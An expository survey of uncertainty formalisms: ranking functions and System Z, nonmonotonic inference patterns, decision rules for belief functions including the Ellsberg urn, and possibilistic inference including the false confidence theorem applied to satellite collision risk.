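Smets's method, conditional embedding, represents each rule "if A then B" by the belief function that commits as little belief as possible while still giving B the right degree of belief once we learn A. This has a better rationale than reading the rule as "not-A or B". But when a rule gives B a belief of 0.9 and leaves the other 0.1 uncommitted, both approaches put a mass of 0.9 on "not-A or B". Even if we commit the other 0.1 to not-B, and do the same for the rule with strength 0.7, the combined belief in B is 0.63. Pearl therefore finds that the difficulties he raised apply to Smets's method too.

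A supporter could still defend the 0.63 as the chance that both rules hold, in which case B must be true whether or not A is. This explains the number but doesn't help someone who wants to know how far to rely on B.

### Birds and penguins with ranks

Under a ranking function κ, the rule "if A then normally B" holds if κ(A and B) is lower than κ(A and not-B), which means it is harder to believe that A is true and B false than that both are true. The difference between the two ranks is the strength of the rule.

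Pearl's System Z constructs suitable ranks from the rules alone:

1. Find the rules that some world confirms without breaking any other rule. A flying bird that isn't a penguin confirms "birds fly" and breaks nothing, so this rule goes on level 1. The penguin rules must wait, because a penguin that is a bird breaks either "birds fly" or "penguins don't fly".
2. Set the level 1 rules aside and repeat. A flightless penguin that is a bird now confirms both penguin rules and breaks nothing, so they go on level 2.
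3. Give each world the level of the highest rule it breaks, or 0 if it breaks none.

| | Bird, not a penguin | Bird and penguin | Neither bird nor penguin | Penguin but not a bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can fly | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cannot fly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Flying birds have rank 0 and flightless birds have rank 1, so birds normally fly. Flightless penguins have rank 1 and flying penguins have rank 2, so penguins normally don't. We therefore conclude that Tweety flies if we learn that Tweety is a bird, and that Tweety doesn't fly if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. The rule "penguins are birds" puts the penguin rules on the higher level. If we replaced it with "birds are penguins", "birds fly" would move to level 2, and we would conclude that an animal that is both a bird and a penguin can fly.

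Ranks also avoid the problem with 0.63. If someone believes B with strength 3 given A, and with strength 2 given not-A, then "A and not-B" has a rank of at least 3 and "not-A and not-B" has a rank of at least 2. The rank of not-B is the lower of the two, so they believe B with strength 2 or more.

System Z's own weakness appears when we add the rule "birds have wings", which goes on level 1 next to "birds fly". A flightless penguin already breaks a level 1 rule, so it has rank 1 whether it has wings or not, and we can't conclude that penguins have wings. We can fix this by adding up penalties for all the broken rules. If the penalty is 1 for each level 1 rule and 2 for each level 2 rule, flightless penguins have rank 1 with wings and rank 2 without. The "c-representations" that Kern-Isberner and colleagues describe are of this kind.

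### Which inferences are safe?

In 1990 Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor listed patterns of inference, known as System P, that any reasonable system for rules with exceptions should allow. Two of these patterns are hardly controversial: A normally implies A, and logically equivalent claims have the same normal consequences. Ranking functions satisfy all of System P and a stronger pattern called Rational Monotonicity.

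| Pattern | What we may infer |
|---|---|
| Right Weakening | If A normally implies B, A normally implies whatever follows logically from B |
| Cut | If A normally implies B, and "A and B" normally implies C, then A normally implies C |
| Cautious Monotonicity | If A normally implies B and normally implies C, then "A and B" normally implies C |
| Or | If A normally implies C, and B normally implies C, then "A or B" normally implies C |
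| Rational Monotonicity | If A normally implies B, and does not normally imply not-C, then "A and C" normally implies B |

Two patterns of inference from classical logic can fail when rules have exceptions. We can't always add a premise and keep the conclusion, since birds normally fly but penguins don't. We also can't always infer from "birds normally fly" that things that don't fly are normally not birds, since most flightless things may be sick birds.

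Kraus and his colleagues proved that a system obeys System P exactly when it is equivalent to ordering worlds by plausibility and believing whatever is true in the most plausible worlds that fit the evidence. Rational Monotonicity corresponds to an order in which all worlds are comparable, as they are with ranks. *Belief Functions and Default Reasoning* (2013) notes that System P alone cannot derive "red birds fly" from "birds fly", because red birds might be another exception. Rational Monotonicity explains how System Z can draw this conclusion.

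These patterns are closely connected to plain belief. Ranks and possibilities keep accepted claims closed under conjunction, but probabilities don't. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Numerical Representations of Acceptance*, find that belief functions generally don't either. According to *Comparative Uncertainty, Belief Functions and Accepted Beliefs* (2013), requiring accepted beliefs to be closed in this way yields all the patterns of System P. The paper leaves open whether we should require it, citing the lottery paradox.

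The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason for doubt. Or, Right Weakening and the inference from A to A together imply that anyone who would conclude H on learning E must already believe "not-E or H". Suppose a person would conclude that all ravens are black after seeing 100 black ones. Before seeing any, they must believe that either all ravens are black or one of the first 100 will not be. Few people willing to generalise from 100 ravens would have such a definite view about when the first exception must appear.

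Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin give an example in which Rational Monotonicity goes wrong. Sophia saw Alice driving a Ford, and she knows that Bob's brother sells Fords. She believes that Alice or Bob owns a certain Ford, but doesn't believe it of either one individually. Then Alice says that her car was rented and she doesn't own one. Rational Monotonicity requires Sophia to keep her belief, and so to conclude that Bob owns the Ford, even though she has lost most of her reason for that belief. Suppose the probability was initially 0.85 that Alice owned it, 0.05 that Bob did and 0.10 that neither did. The probability of "Alice or Bob" was then 0.9, but once Alice is ruled out, the probability that Bob owns it is only one third.

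Defenders answer that such stories describe Sophia's beliefs or her new information in too little detail. They could say, for instance, that Sophia also learns from Alice's statement that her evidence was misleading. But a ranking function over the three possible owners cannot represent this, so Sophia needs a larger frame that includes her reasons.

There is some evidence on how people handle such rules. When people hear that Lisa will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one, most conclude that she will study late. They become much more reluctant to conclude this if they also hear that she will study late if the library is open. Kern-Isberner and colleagues report that inference with ranks reproduces this effect only with further assumptions about what people already know.

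### Probabilities with large steps

Probability can support the same patterns if we make the rules extreme enough. Ernest Adams counted a conclusion as following from a set of rules if we can bring its probability as close to 1 as we like by making the probabilities of the rules high enough. Suppose at most a share ε of penguins fly, and at least a share 1 − ε of them are birds. Then

P(flies | penguin and bird) ≤ P(flies | penguin) / P(bird | penguin) ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

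With ε = 0.01, this is about 0.01, no matter how reliably other birds fly. Lehmann and Magidor proved that Adams's definition is equivalent to System P.

Real probabilities fall below 1, and accepting whatever is more probable than not violates the Or pattern. For example, in a group of ten pupils, four take both French and German and play chess. Three others take only French and three take only German, and none of these six plays chess. Most pupils who take French play chess (four out of seven), and so do most who take German. But only four out of the ten who take French or German play chess.

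The policy does work for a special class of distributions, in which each world is more probable than all the less probable worlds together. The literature calls them big-stepped probabilities, and *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) traces them to Paul Snow's "atomic bound systems". For a bird called Tweety, we might have:

| World | Probability | All later worlds together |
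|---|---|---|
| Flies, not a penguin | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Flightless penguin | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Flightless, not a penguin | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Flying penguin | 0.03 | 0 |

Tweety flies with probability 0.63. If we learn that Tweety is a penguin, the probability of flying falls to 0.03/0.33, or about 0.09. In each case, a claim is more probable than its denial exactly when it is true in the most probable remaining world. The accepted claims are therefore consistent, include everything that follows from them and obey the Or rule, just as with ranks. Conditioning preserves the large steps, so this holds whatever we learn.

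These probabilities are additive, so "Tweety flies" is more probable than "Tweety flies and isn't a penguin", whereas a possibility measure would give the two the same value. *A Unified framework for order-of-magnitude confidence relations* (2012) shows that such probabilities refine possibility orders, and that how they rank propositions depends only on the order of the worlds. For example, we could change 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03 to 0.52, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.03 without altering any comparison between two propositions.

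This requires a very uneven distribution. With 20 worlds, the least probable must have a probability below 1 in 500,000, and no two of the more probable worlds can be equally likely. The steps also depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. If we divide "flies, not a penguin" into three species with probability 0.2 each, then for each species we accept that Tweety doesn't belong to it, because that has probability 0.8. But Tweety belongs to one of the three with probability 0.6, so we no longer accept the conjunction of the claims we accept individually.

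## Making choices and placing bets

A person may accept that their house will not burn down and still be wise to insure it, because a fire would cost them so much. Decisions depend on the stakes as well as on what is plausible. Probability theory combines the two in expected utility, which weights how good each result of an act would be (its utility) by the probability of that result. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms chooses as if they were maximising expected utility with additive probabilities. The alternatives to probability need their own decision rules, which usually violate one of Savage's axioms.

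### The worst, the best and the average

The belief function for Ellsberg's urn puts mass 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. A bet on black wins in one world of the second set and loses in the other, so we have to decide what the bet is worth on the set as a whole. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews the proposals. Most of them give the act a value on each focal set and then average these values, weighted by mass. The value on a focal set can be:

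- **Choquet expectation:** the worst utility the act can have in the set.
- **Hurwicz's criterion:** α times the worst utility plus 1 − α times the best, where α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures pessimism.
- **Pignistic expectation:** the plain average of the utilities in the set.

The Choquet expectation is also the smallest expected utility that any probability function in the family gives the act. The pignistic expectation is an ordinary expected utility, calculated with the pignistic probability

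BetP(w) = the sum of m(A)/|A| over all focal sets A that contain w

where |A| is the number of worlds in A. For the urn, this gives each colour 1/3.

Ellsberg asked people to choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". Many chose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. No probability function fits both choices, because adding yellow to both sides cannot reverse the order of red and black. If the prize has utility 1, the bets are worth:

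| Bet | Choquet | Hurwicz, α = 0.6 | Pignistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Black | 0 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Red or yellow | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Black or yellow | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The Choquet expectation agrees with the common choices, and so does Hurwicz's criterion when α is above 1/2. Pignistic probability gives the two bets in each pair the same value, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

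Giang and Shenoy (2012), in *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions*, object that the Choquet method ranks bets differently depending on whether it is applied to belief or to plausibility. With plausibility, black is worth 0.67 and beats red. The rankings do differ, but using plausibility amounts to assuming the best case in each focal set, so they express different attitudes to missing information. Giang and Shenoy's own method applies to belief functions whose focal sets fall into separate groups and are nested within each group, as in the urn. It uses probability for which group occurs and possibility for what happens within that group. The person has to say what a bet is worth when winning and losing are both fully possible. If they say 0.4, the four bets get exactly the values in the Hurwicz column. Giang and Shenoy complain that little is known about how to choose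 α, but a person using their method also needs some basis for choosing 0.4.

Shafer avoided utilities in a paper written in 1982 and published in 2016. According to Denœux, Shafer thought that we cannot say how good it would be to own a new car without judging how likely we are to fall ill or lose our driving licence. He proposed that people list their goals and give each a weight. An act's score for each goal is the goal's weight times the sum of the belief and the plausibility that the act will achieve it. If the only goal is to win the prize, the bets on red and black each score 2/3 and the other two bets each score 4/3, so this method also leaves the bets in each pair equal.

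### Is it a mistake to prefer red and "black or yellow"?

Ellsberg's subjects broke the sure-thing principle. Under this axiom, if a person would not prefer act f to act g on learning that B is true, and would not prefer f to g on learning that B is false, then they do not prefer f to g now. Let B be "the ball is yellow". If B is true, the two bets in each pair have the same result. If B is false, each pair is a choice between red and black. Someone who prefers red in the first pair must therefore prefer red to black on learning that the ball is not yellow, and someone who prefers "black or yellow" in the second pair must prefer black to red on learning the same thing.

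Defenders of the common choices can answer that yellow matters even though it affects both bets equally. Adding yellow to black turns a bet with an unknown chance into one with a chance of exactly 2/3, while adding it to red turns a bet with a known chance into one with an unknown chance. A person who cares how well they know the odds has a reason to treat the pairs differently.

Pearl thinks that violating the principle leads to foolish behaviour. He imagines a prisoner who prefers to wait for the verdict, but would try to escape after hearing the jailer's answer to a question, whatever the answer was. Pearl accepts that the principle has exceptions, but says they usually involve acts that influence the outcome, which a bet on an urn does not do.

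The urn can produce a similar result with money. Suppose someone who values bets by Choquet expectation holds a ticket that pays 1 on "red or yellow". They will pay 0.10 to exchange it for a ticket on "black or yellow", because the first ticket is worth 1/3 to them and the second 2/3. Someone then draws a ball and reveals only whether it is yellow. If it is, both tickets win and the exchange gained them nothing for their 0.10. If it is not, the generalized Bayes rule gives red a lower probability of 1/3 and black a lower probability of 0, so they pay another 0.10 to change back and are 0.20 poorer than if they had kept the original ticket.

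Dempster conditioning prevents this loss, because after "not yellow" it gives red 1/3 and black 2/3, and the person keeps the new ticket. But it creates the same problem in the other pair, where someone with a ticket on black will pay to exchange it for one on red, and pay again to change back if the ball is not yellow.

A person who foresees this can avoid the loss by declining the first exchange, or by making it and resolving not to make the second. But they can then no longer choose at each step by looking only at what the tickets are worth at that moment. Breaking the principle is therefore a disadvantage for people who face a series of choices. This disadvantage doesn't arise for someone who makes Ellsberg's choices once and then sees the ball.

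Another response is to stop ranking every pair of acts. Under the maximality rule, a person prefers one act to another only if every probability function in the family gives the first a higher expected utility. Red and black are then incomparable, as are the two bets in the other pair. The person may choose either, but has no reason to pay for an exchange, so the losses above do not arise. E-admissibility, a stricter rule, allows an act only if a single probability function in the family makes it at least as good as every other available act.

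Suppose the options are a bet on black, a bet on yellow and a certain 0.32. The certain payment has the highest Choquet expectation, since either bet might have no chance of winning. Maximality also allows it, because each bet is worse under some composition of the urn. But E-admissibility excludes it, because black and yellow have a total probability of 2/3, so one of them always has a probability of at least 1/3. This seems harsh on someone who can't tell which bet is the good one. According to Denœux, Teddy Seidenfeld compared E-admissibility with the worst-case rule and favoured E-admissibility for sequences of decisions.

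### Believing one way and betting another

Smets agreed with Bayesians that people who have to bet should use additive probabilities, partly because this protects them from a Dutch book, but he denied that their beliefs must therefore be additive. *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (Smets 2013, a paper from around 1990) distinguishes a "credal" level, at which people hold and revise beliefs, from a "pignistic" level, at which they act. "Pignistic" comes from *pignus*, Latin for a bet. People have many beliefs they never act on, so Smets saw no reason why the requirements of betting should govern all of them.

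Smets derived the pignistic formula from a few conditions on how to turn beliefs into betting probabilities. The most important condition concerns mixtures. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two urns we will draw from. We can convert our beliefs about each urn into probabilities and average the results, or average the beliefs and convert the average. Smets required both methods to give the same probabilities. He also required that renaming the worlds make no difference and that beliefs which are already probabilities stay as they are. Only one conversion satisfies all his conditions, and it divides each mass equally among the worlds in its set.

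Giang and Shenoy find it ironic that this brings back the principle of indifference, since people turned to belief functions largely to avoid it. In *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities*, Smets (2013) considers bets on a random process whose probabilities are only partly known. He concludes that the betting probability is the average over all the probability functions that remain possible. A Bayesian who considers those functions equally likely gets the same number, although Smets says he derived it differently.

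The betting probabilities also depend on the frame, as the principle of indifference does. In an example from Denœux, an investor knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur. These are the two best of the available stocks by average utility:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average | Average with scenario 1 split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock A | 49 | 70 | 2 | 40.3 | 42.5 |
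| Stock B | 22 | 76 | 25 | 41.0 | 36.3 |

Stock B is slightly better. But if the investor divides scenario 1 into "scenario 1, with life on Mars" and "scenario 1, without life on Mars", scenario 1 counts twice and stock A becomes the better choice. If the investor then learned that there is no life on Mars, they would switch back to stock B.

Smets answered that people must choose a "betting frame" before they convert their beliefs into probabilities. Denœux replies that it is not always clear how to choose one. He also reports Wilson's result that the pignistic expectation can range from the worst-case expectation to the best-case one, depending on how one divides the worlds more finely. The choice of frame therefore affects decisions much as the choice of α does in Hurwicz's criterion, but it is easier to overlook.

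*An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) notes that the pignistic rule can also prefer an act that is never better than its rival and sometimes worse, if the mass is divided among possible results instead of states. Suppose we know nothing about which of three states is actual. One act has utilities 0, 1 and 100 in the three states, and the other has 0, 0 and 100. The first act is at least as good in every state, but its three possible results average 33.7, while the second act's two possible results, 0 and 100, average 50, so the rule prefers the second act.

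Jaffray ruled this out with the axiom that if the worst and best results in one set are at least as good as the worst and best in another, a person who knows nothing more should like the first set at least as much. Together with counterparts of the usual axioms for expected utility, this implies a form of Hurwicz's criterion in which α may vary with the worst and best results, and it excludes the pignistic rule. Jaffray's rule treats the two acts above as equal, which is better than preferring the worse one, but it gives the person no reason to choose the act with the extra 1. Before applying the rule, it would be sensible to discard any act that is never better and sometimes worse than another.

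### Learn first or convert first?

Suppose Alma, Boris or Cyril stole a painting, and the evidence puts mass 1/2 on {Alma} and 1/2 on {Boris, Cyril}. We then learn that Cyril has an alibi. We can update the masses by Dempster conditioning and then convert them to pignistic probabilities, or convert them first and then condition the probabilities in the ordinary way.

| | Alma | Boris | Cyril |
|---|---|---|---|
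| Pignistic probability before the alibi | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Convert, then learn | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Learn, then convert | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

On Smets's view, only the last row is right. Beliefs respond to evidence, while betting probabilities are made for one decision and then discarded. This position is consistent, but some decisions concern what to do if a certain fact comes to light. Before the alibi, someone who uses pignistic probabilities will pay up to 2/3 for a bet on Alma that is cancelled with a full refund if the thief is Cyril. After the alibi, they will sell the same bet for 1/2. Paul Snow questioned whether Smets's theory protects people from a Dutch book. Denœux reports that Smets wrote a rebuttal that was never published, and thinks the dispute deserves another look.

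The plausibility transform, an alternative defended by Frans Voorbraak and by Barry Cobb and Prakash Shenoy, makes the probability of each world proportional to its plausibility. It gives the same answer whether we update before or after applying it. All three suspects have plausibility 1/2, so each gets probability 1/3, and after the alibi Alma and Boris get 1/2 each. The order doesn't matter because Dempster's rule multiplies the plausibilities of single worlds and rescales the results, as Bayes' rule does with prior probabilities and likelihoods.

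The transform changes probabilities that we already know. In the urn, the plausibilities are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for each of the other colours, so red gets (1/3)/(5/3) = 0.2, although exactly a third of the balls are red. Someone who used this number would sell a bet on red for 0.25 and lose 0.08 on average. The transform also gives black 0.4, which favours a bet on black over one on red, but most of Ellsberg's subjects chose red. Denœux knows of no argument for using the transform to make decisions, as opposed to approximating a belief function.

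No other conversion can do better on both counts:

1. The evidence gives Alma exactly 1/2, so a conversion that respects known probabilities must give her 1/2.
2. After Cyril's alibi, Dempster conditioning gives Alma and Boris 1/2 each. If the order is to make no difference, they must have had equal probabilities before the alibi, so Boris must have had 1/2.
3. If Boris had been the one with the alibi, the same argument would give Cyril 1/2.
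4. The three probabilities add up to 3/2, which is impossible.

The disagreement therefore comes from Dempster conditioning as much as from the conversion. Replacing Dempster conditioning with the generalized Bayes rule does not restore agreement, because Alma then gets a pignistic probability of 3/4 if she learns the evidence before converting.

### Choosing with possibilities

Possibility measures are belief functions, so people who take the sizes of the degrees seriously can use any of the rules above. People who can only put things in order cannot multiply and add. For them, Dubois, Prade and Régis Sabbadin proposed a pessimistic utility:

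value of f = the smallest, over all states s, of max(1 − π(s), u(f(s)))

A state lowers the value of an act only if the state is fairly possible and the act turns out badly in it. For a bet with utility 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the value is the necessity of winning, so Anna's bet that her parcel will come before Friday has value 0.8. Because the formula compares possibilities with utilities, both must be on a common scale, and ordering each separately is not enough.

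Suppose two states have possibilities 1 and 0.6. The corresponding belief function assigns mass 0.4 to the first state alone and 0.6 to the set containing both.

| Utility in the two states | Pessimistic utility | Choquet expectation | Pignistic expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

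The pessimistic utility gives the acts worth (0.4, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) the same value, although (0.4, 1) is just as good in the first state and much better in the second. The calculations are min(max(0, 0.4), max(0.4, 1)) = 0.4 and min(max(0, 0.4), max(0.4, 0.4)) = 0.4. The Choquet expectation also ties these two acts, so we can attribute the tie to considering only the worst case. But the Choquet expectation separates the last two acts, while the pessimistic utility ties them even though one is twice as good as the other in the fully possible state.

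An optimistic version takes the largest value of min(π(s), u(f(s))). It separates both of these pairs, but ties an act worth (1, 0) with one worth (1, 1). Discarding any act that is never better and sometimes worse than another would break all these ties. It would not help with a choice between (0.4, 1) and (0.41, 0.41), where the pessimistic rule gives up 0.59 in the second state to gain 0.01 in the first. A person whose numbers express only an order can't object that the gain is too small for the loss, because the sizes of the differences have no meaning on their scale.

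### Insuring a house with ranks

Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs*, offer a similar theory for ranking functions. They adapt the standard axioms for expected utility to lotteries whose prizes have ranks instead of probabilities. The person compares each prize with a lottery that gives either the best prize or the worst. If the best prize has rank x in that lottery and the worst has rank y, the utility of the prize is the pair (x, y). At least one of the two numbers must be 0, and a higher value of y − x is better. The utility of any other lottery is then

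U(lottery) = the smallest, over its prizes i, of (rank of i) + U(i)

where we add the rank to both numbers in the pair and find the smallest value separately for each position.

A homeowner gives "my house will burn down" rank 3. The best result is to pay no premium and have no fire, with utility (0, ∞), and the worst is an uninsured fire, with utility (∞, 0). Going without insurance is worth (0, 3). The homeowner thinks that paying the premium, with full compensation for any fire, is as good as a lottery in which the worst result has rank 5. Insurance is therefore worth (0, 5), so they buy it, even though they believe that the house won't burn down. If the fire had rank 6, they would go without. Ranks can therefore explain why a sensible person does not always act on a plain belief.

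The method requires every prize to be as good as some lottery between the best and worst prizes, and because ranks are whole numbers, these lotteries come in steps. Giang and Shenoy admit that this requirement may look too strong. They compare the lotteries to the knots of a fishing net, and a person must treat any prize that falls between two knots as equal to one of them. Premiums of 100 and 101, for example, must be either equally good or at least one whole rank apart.

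A more serious limit is that the formula uses only the lowest rank at which each kind of result can occur, so it ignores how many ways there are to win or lose. In the fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, holding one ticket and holding 999 both have utility (0, 0), so a person with one ticket would have no reason to accept another 998 as a gift. A company insuring 1,000 similar houses would be in the same position as the owner of the machine with 1,000 parts, and would believe it will never have to pay a claim.

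## Drawing conclusions from data without a prior

An insurer can estimate the risk of fire from records of past fires, but needs a rule for turning such data into degrees of belief. Bayes' rule does this for someone who has a prior, which is a probability assigned to each value of the unknown quantity before seeing the data. People without one often follow the principle of indifference and use a flat prior, which treats all values alike. If they instead start from the family of all priors, Gong and Meng point out that the generalized Bayes rule leaves their beliefs unchanged, however strong the data are.

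### Dempster's programme

R. A. Fisher tried to draw conclusions from data without a prior. Suppose an instrument measures an unknown number θ and shows x = θ + u, where the error u follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it shows 1.96, then θ = 1.96 − u. Fisher kept using the normal distribution for u after the reading. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, recounts that Dempster described this step as "continuing to regard" u as random. θ then has a normal distribution around 1.96, and the probability that it is greater than 0 is 0.975, the same as with a flat prior.

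Dempster extended the idea to data that leave several values of θ open. Let θ be a coin's chance of landing heads, and suppose each toss lands heads if a number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, is at most θ. After one head, we know only that θ lies between u and 1. These intervals are the focal sets of a belief function. The interval lies above 1/2 if u does, so the belief that the coin favours heads is 1/2 and the plausibility is 1. If the next toss is tails, θ must lie between the first number and the second. Dempster's rule removes the pairs in which the first number is larger, and the belief and plausibility become 1/4 and 3/4. The frame contains every chance from 0 to 1, so this method doesn't need the finite list of chances that Wang objected to.

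For the instrument, each possible error leaves only one value of θ, so Dempster's belief function is the same as Fisher's additive distribution. It summarizes the data, but there is no general guarantee about how often such summaries mislead people.

### Noisy data and safe satellites

*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows how an additive summary can mislead. Two satellites will soon pass each other, and tracking data give an estimate of how far apart they will be. They collide if the true distance is less than their combined radius, say 10 metres. The standard calculation uses a normal distribution, centred on the estimate, for their relative position in a plane across their paths. In the table, the standard error is the typical size of the tracking error in each direction.

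| Standard error | Collision probability if the estimated distance is 50 m | Collision probability if the estimated distance is 0 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.00001 | 0.39 |
| 20 m | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| 35 m | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| 100 m | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

With an estimate of 50 metres, the collision probability first rises as the data get worse and then falls. Engineers call the fall "probability dilution". It happens because the distribution spreads over a growing area while the collision region stays the same size. Worse tracking doesn't make the satellites any safer, because it doesn't move them, whereas a stronger push in a random direction from a faulty thruster could make a collision less likely.

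The last column shows a more serious problem. If the standard error is 100 metres, the probability of a safe pass is at least 0.995 whatever the tracking data are, even if the satellites are heading straight for each other. Balch and colleagues report that errors of hundreds of metres are usual. Lowering the alarm threshold only partly solves this. A NASA team treated any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. That threshold catches 91% of head-on collisions when the standard error is 10 times the combined radius, 65% when the error is 20 times the radius, and none when it is more than about 34 times.

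### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that every ordinary additive method has this weakness for some claims. Suppose a method turns any data x into an additive belief function Bel over the values of a continuous parameter, and its density almost always has a finite maximum. Then for any θ, and any α and p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and for which

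P_θ(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p

Here θ is the true value, and P_θ is the chance of getting data of a certain kind when θ is true. Since A does not contain θ, the claim that the true value is in A is false. The belief may fall short of certainty by at most α, and p is the minimum chance that it is that high. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.99, for example, some false claim receives a belief of at least 0.95 in at least 99% of data sets. A may depend on θ, α and p but not on the data, so the same false claim repeatedly receives high belief. The theorem does not imply that this happens to every false claim, or that anyone would be interested in A.

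Martin restates the result using the false confidence rate of a claim H:

FCR(α, H) = the largest value, over all θ outside H, of P_θ(Bel(H) > 1 − α)

In these terms, for any α and any rate below 1, some claim has a false confidence rate above that rate.

The instrument illustrates the proof:

1. The normal density around the reading is never above 0.4.
2. An interval of width 0.1 around the true value therefore never gets a probability above 0.04.
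3. By additivity, the false claim that θ lies outside this interval always gets at least 0.96.

In other problems the density may have no fixed maximum. We then choose a height that the density stays below with chance at least p, and make the interval narrow enough for that height. More data make the density taller, so the interval has to be narrower, but a narrow enough interval always exists.

Only the third step needs additivity, so a non-additive belief function can avoid the problem. But not every one does, since a non-additive belief function can be so close to a probability function that it misleads almost as often.

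### From likelihoods to possibilities

Martin's alternative, called a possibilistic inferential model, produces a possibility measure. For an instrument reading of 1.96, it works like this:

1. Rank the values of θ by relative likelihood, R(x, θ), which is the likelihood of θ divided by the largest likelihood of any value. For the instrument this is e^(−(x − θ)²/2), so 1.96 gets 1 and 0 gets 0.15.
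2. Give each θ the chance that, if it were true, new data X would fit it no better than the actual data do: π(θ) = P_θ(R(X, θ) ≤ R(x, θ)). For θ = 0, this is the chance of a reading at least 1.96 away from 0, which is 0.05.
3. Use the max rule to find the possibility, and hence the necessity, of every claim.

The second step puts the likelihoods on a common scale, in the same way as the "most informative" translation of probabilities into possibilities.

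| Claim about θ | Flat-prior probability | Necessity | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater than 0 | 0.975 | 0.95 | 1 |
| At most 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Between 0 and 3.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Not within 0.05 of 2 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.99 |

The proof of the theorem uses claims like the one in the last row. That claim covers almost the whole line, so the flat prior makes it very probable. Its necessity is 0 because the value that fits the data best, 1.96, is within 0.05 of 2, a range which the claim excludes.

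An older version of the method, by Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu, shows how it differs from Dempster's. Once the instrument has given its reading, the error u is a fixed but unknown number. Dempster in effect draws a new error v from the normal distribution and puts θ at the single point 1.96 − v, which is above 0 with chance 0.975. Martin and Liu try to capture the actual error in an interval from −|v| to |v|, which puts θ within |v| of 1.96. This interval for θ lies entirely above 0 with chance only 0.95. The intervals for different values of v are nested, so they give a possibility measure.

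In return for the lower number we get the validity guarantee. For every false claim H and every α,

P_θ(N(H) ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α

So a false claim gets a necessity of 0.95 or more in at most 5% of data sets. The proof is short:

1. If H is false, the true θ is one of the values in not-H.
2. If N(H) is at least 1 − α, then Π(not-H) is at most α, and so π(θ) is too.
3. By the second step of the construction, this happens with chance at most α when θ is true.

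The same rare event covers every false claim, so the guarantee holds even if someone chooses a claim after seeing the data.

Much of this is familiar statistics. The possibility of 0.05 for θ = 0 is a p-value, and the values with possibility of at least 0.05, from 0 to 3.92, form a 95% confidence interval, meaning that intervals found this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time. Martin thinks people misuse these tools because textbooks say they are not probabilities of hypotheses and then offer no other interpretation. On Martin's account, a p-value measures how plausible a hypothesis is given the data. The numbers are often the same as in standard statistics, but we now have a rule for turning them into a degree of belief in any claim.

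For the satellites, the construction gives a collision the possibility e^(−(D − R)²/(2S²)), where D is the estimated distance, R the combined radius and S the standard error, provided that D is greater than R. With an estimate of 50 metres, the two measures of belief in a safe pass are:

| Standard error | Probability of no collision | Necessity of no collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.99999 | 0.9997 |
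| 20 m | 0.994 | 0.86 |
| 35 m | 0.985 | 0.48 |
| 100 m | 0.996 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 m | 0.99995 | 0.0008 |

The necessity falls steadily as the data get worse. Balch and colleagues recommend a similar rule, in which an operator draws a confidence region around each satellite's estimated position and moves a satellite if the regions come too close. With regions of about 99.9% confidence, this rule would miss at most 0.23% of impending collisions if the errors are normal and unbiased.

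### Which false claims get high belief?

Nobody is likely to ask whether θ is outside a tiny interval that contains the truth. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, accept that the existence of such claims is not worrying by itself, and look for claims that are more worrying. In one example, two quantities have true means of 0.1 and 0.01, so the ratio of the means is 10. With 100 observations of each and a standard deviation of 1, a Bayesian analysis with default priors usually puts the probability that the ratio is between 6 and 14 at 0.05 or less.

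In this example, the standard error of the second mean is ten times the mean, so the data are very weak and we should not expect them to support a ratio near 10. But the analysis also assigns at least 0.95 to the false claim that the ratio is outside that range, when it would be better to say that the data don't settle the matter. Martin has a similar example about where a regression line crosses zero, a question scientists do ask.

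In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, Martin (2024) traces false confidence to hypotheses with curved boundaries. Suppose we measure a position on a plane with a standard error of 1 in each direction, and the true position is exactly 1 unit from the origin. The claim that it is more than 1 unit away is false, but a flat prior always gives it a probability above 0.6. Even a reading exactly at the origin gives e^(−1/2), or about 0.61.

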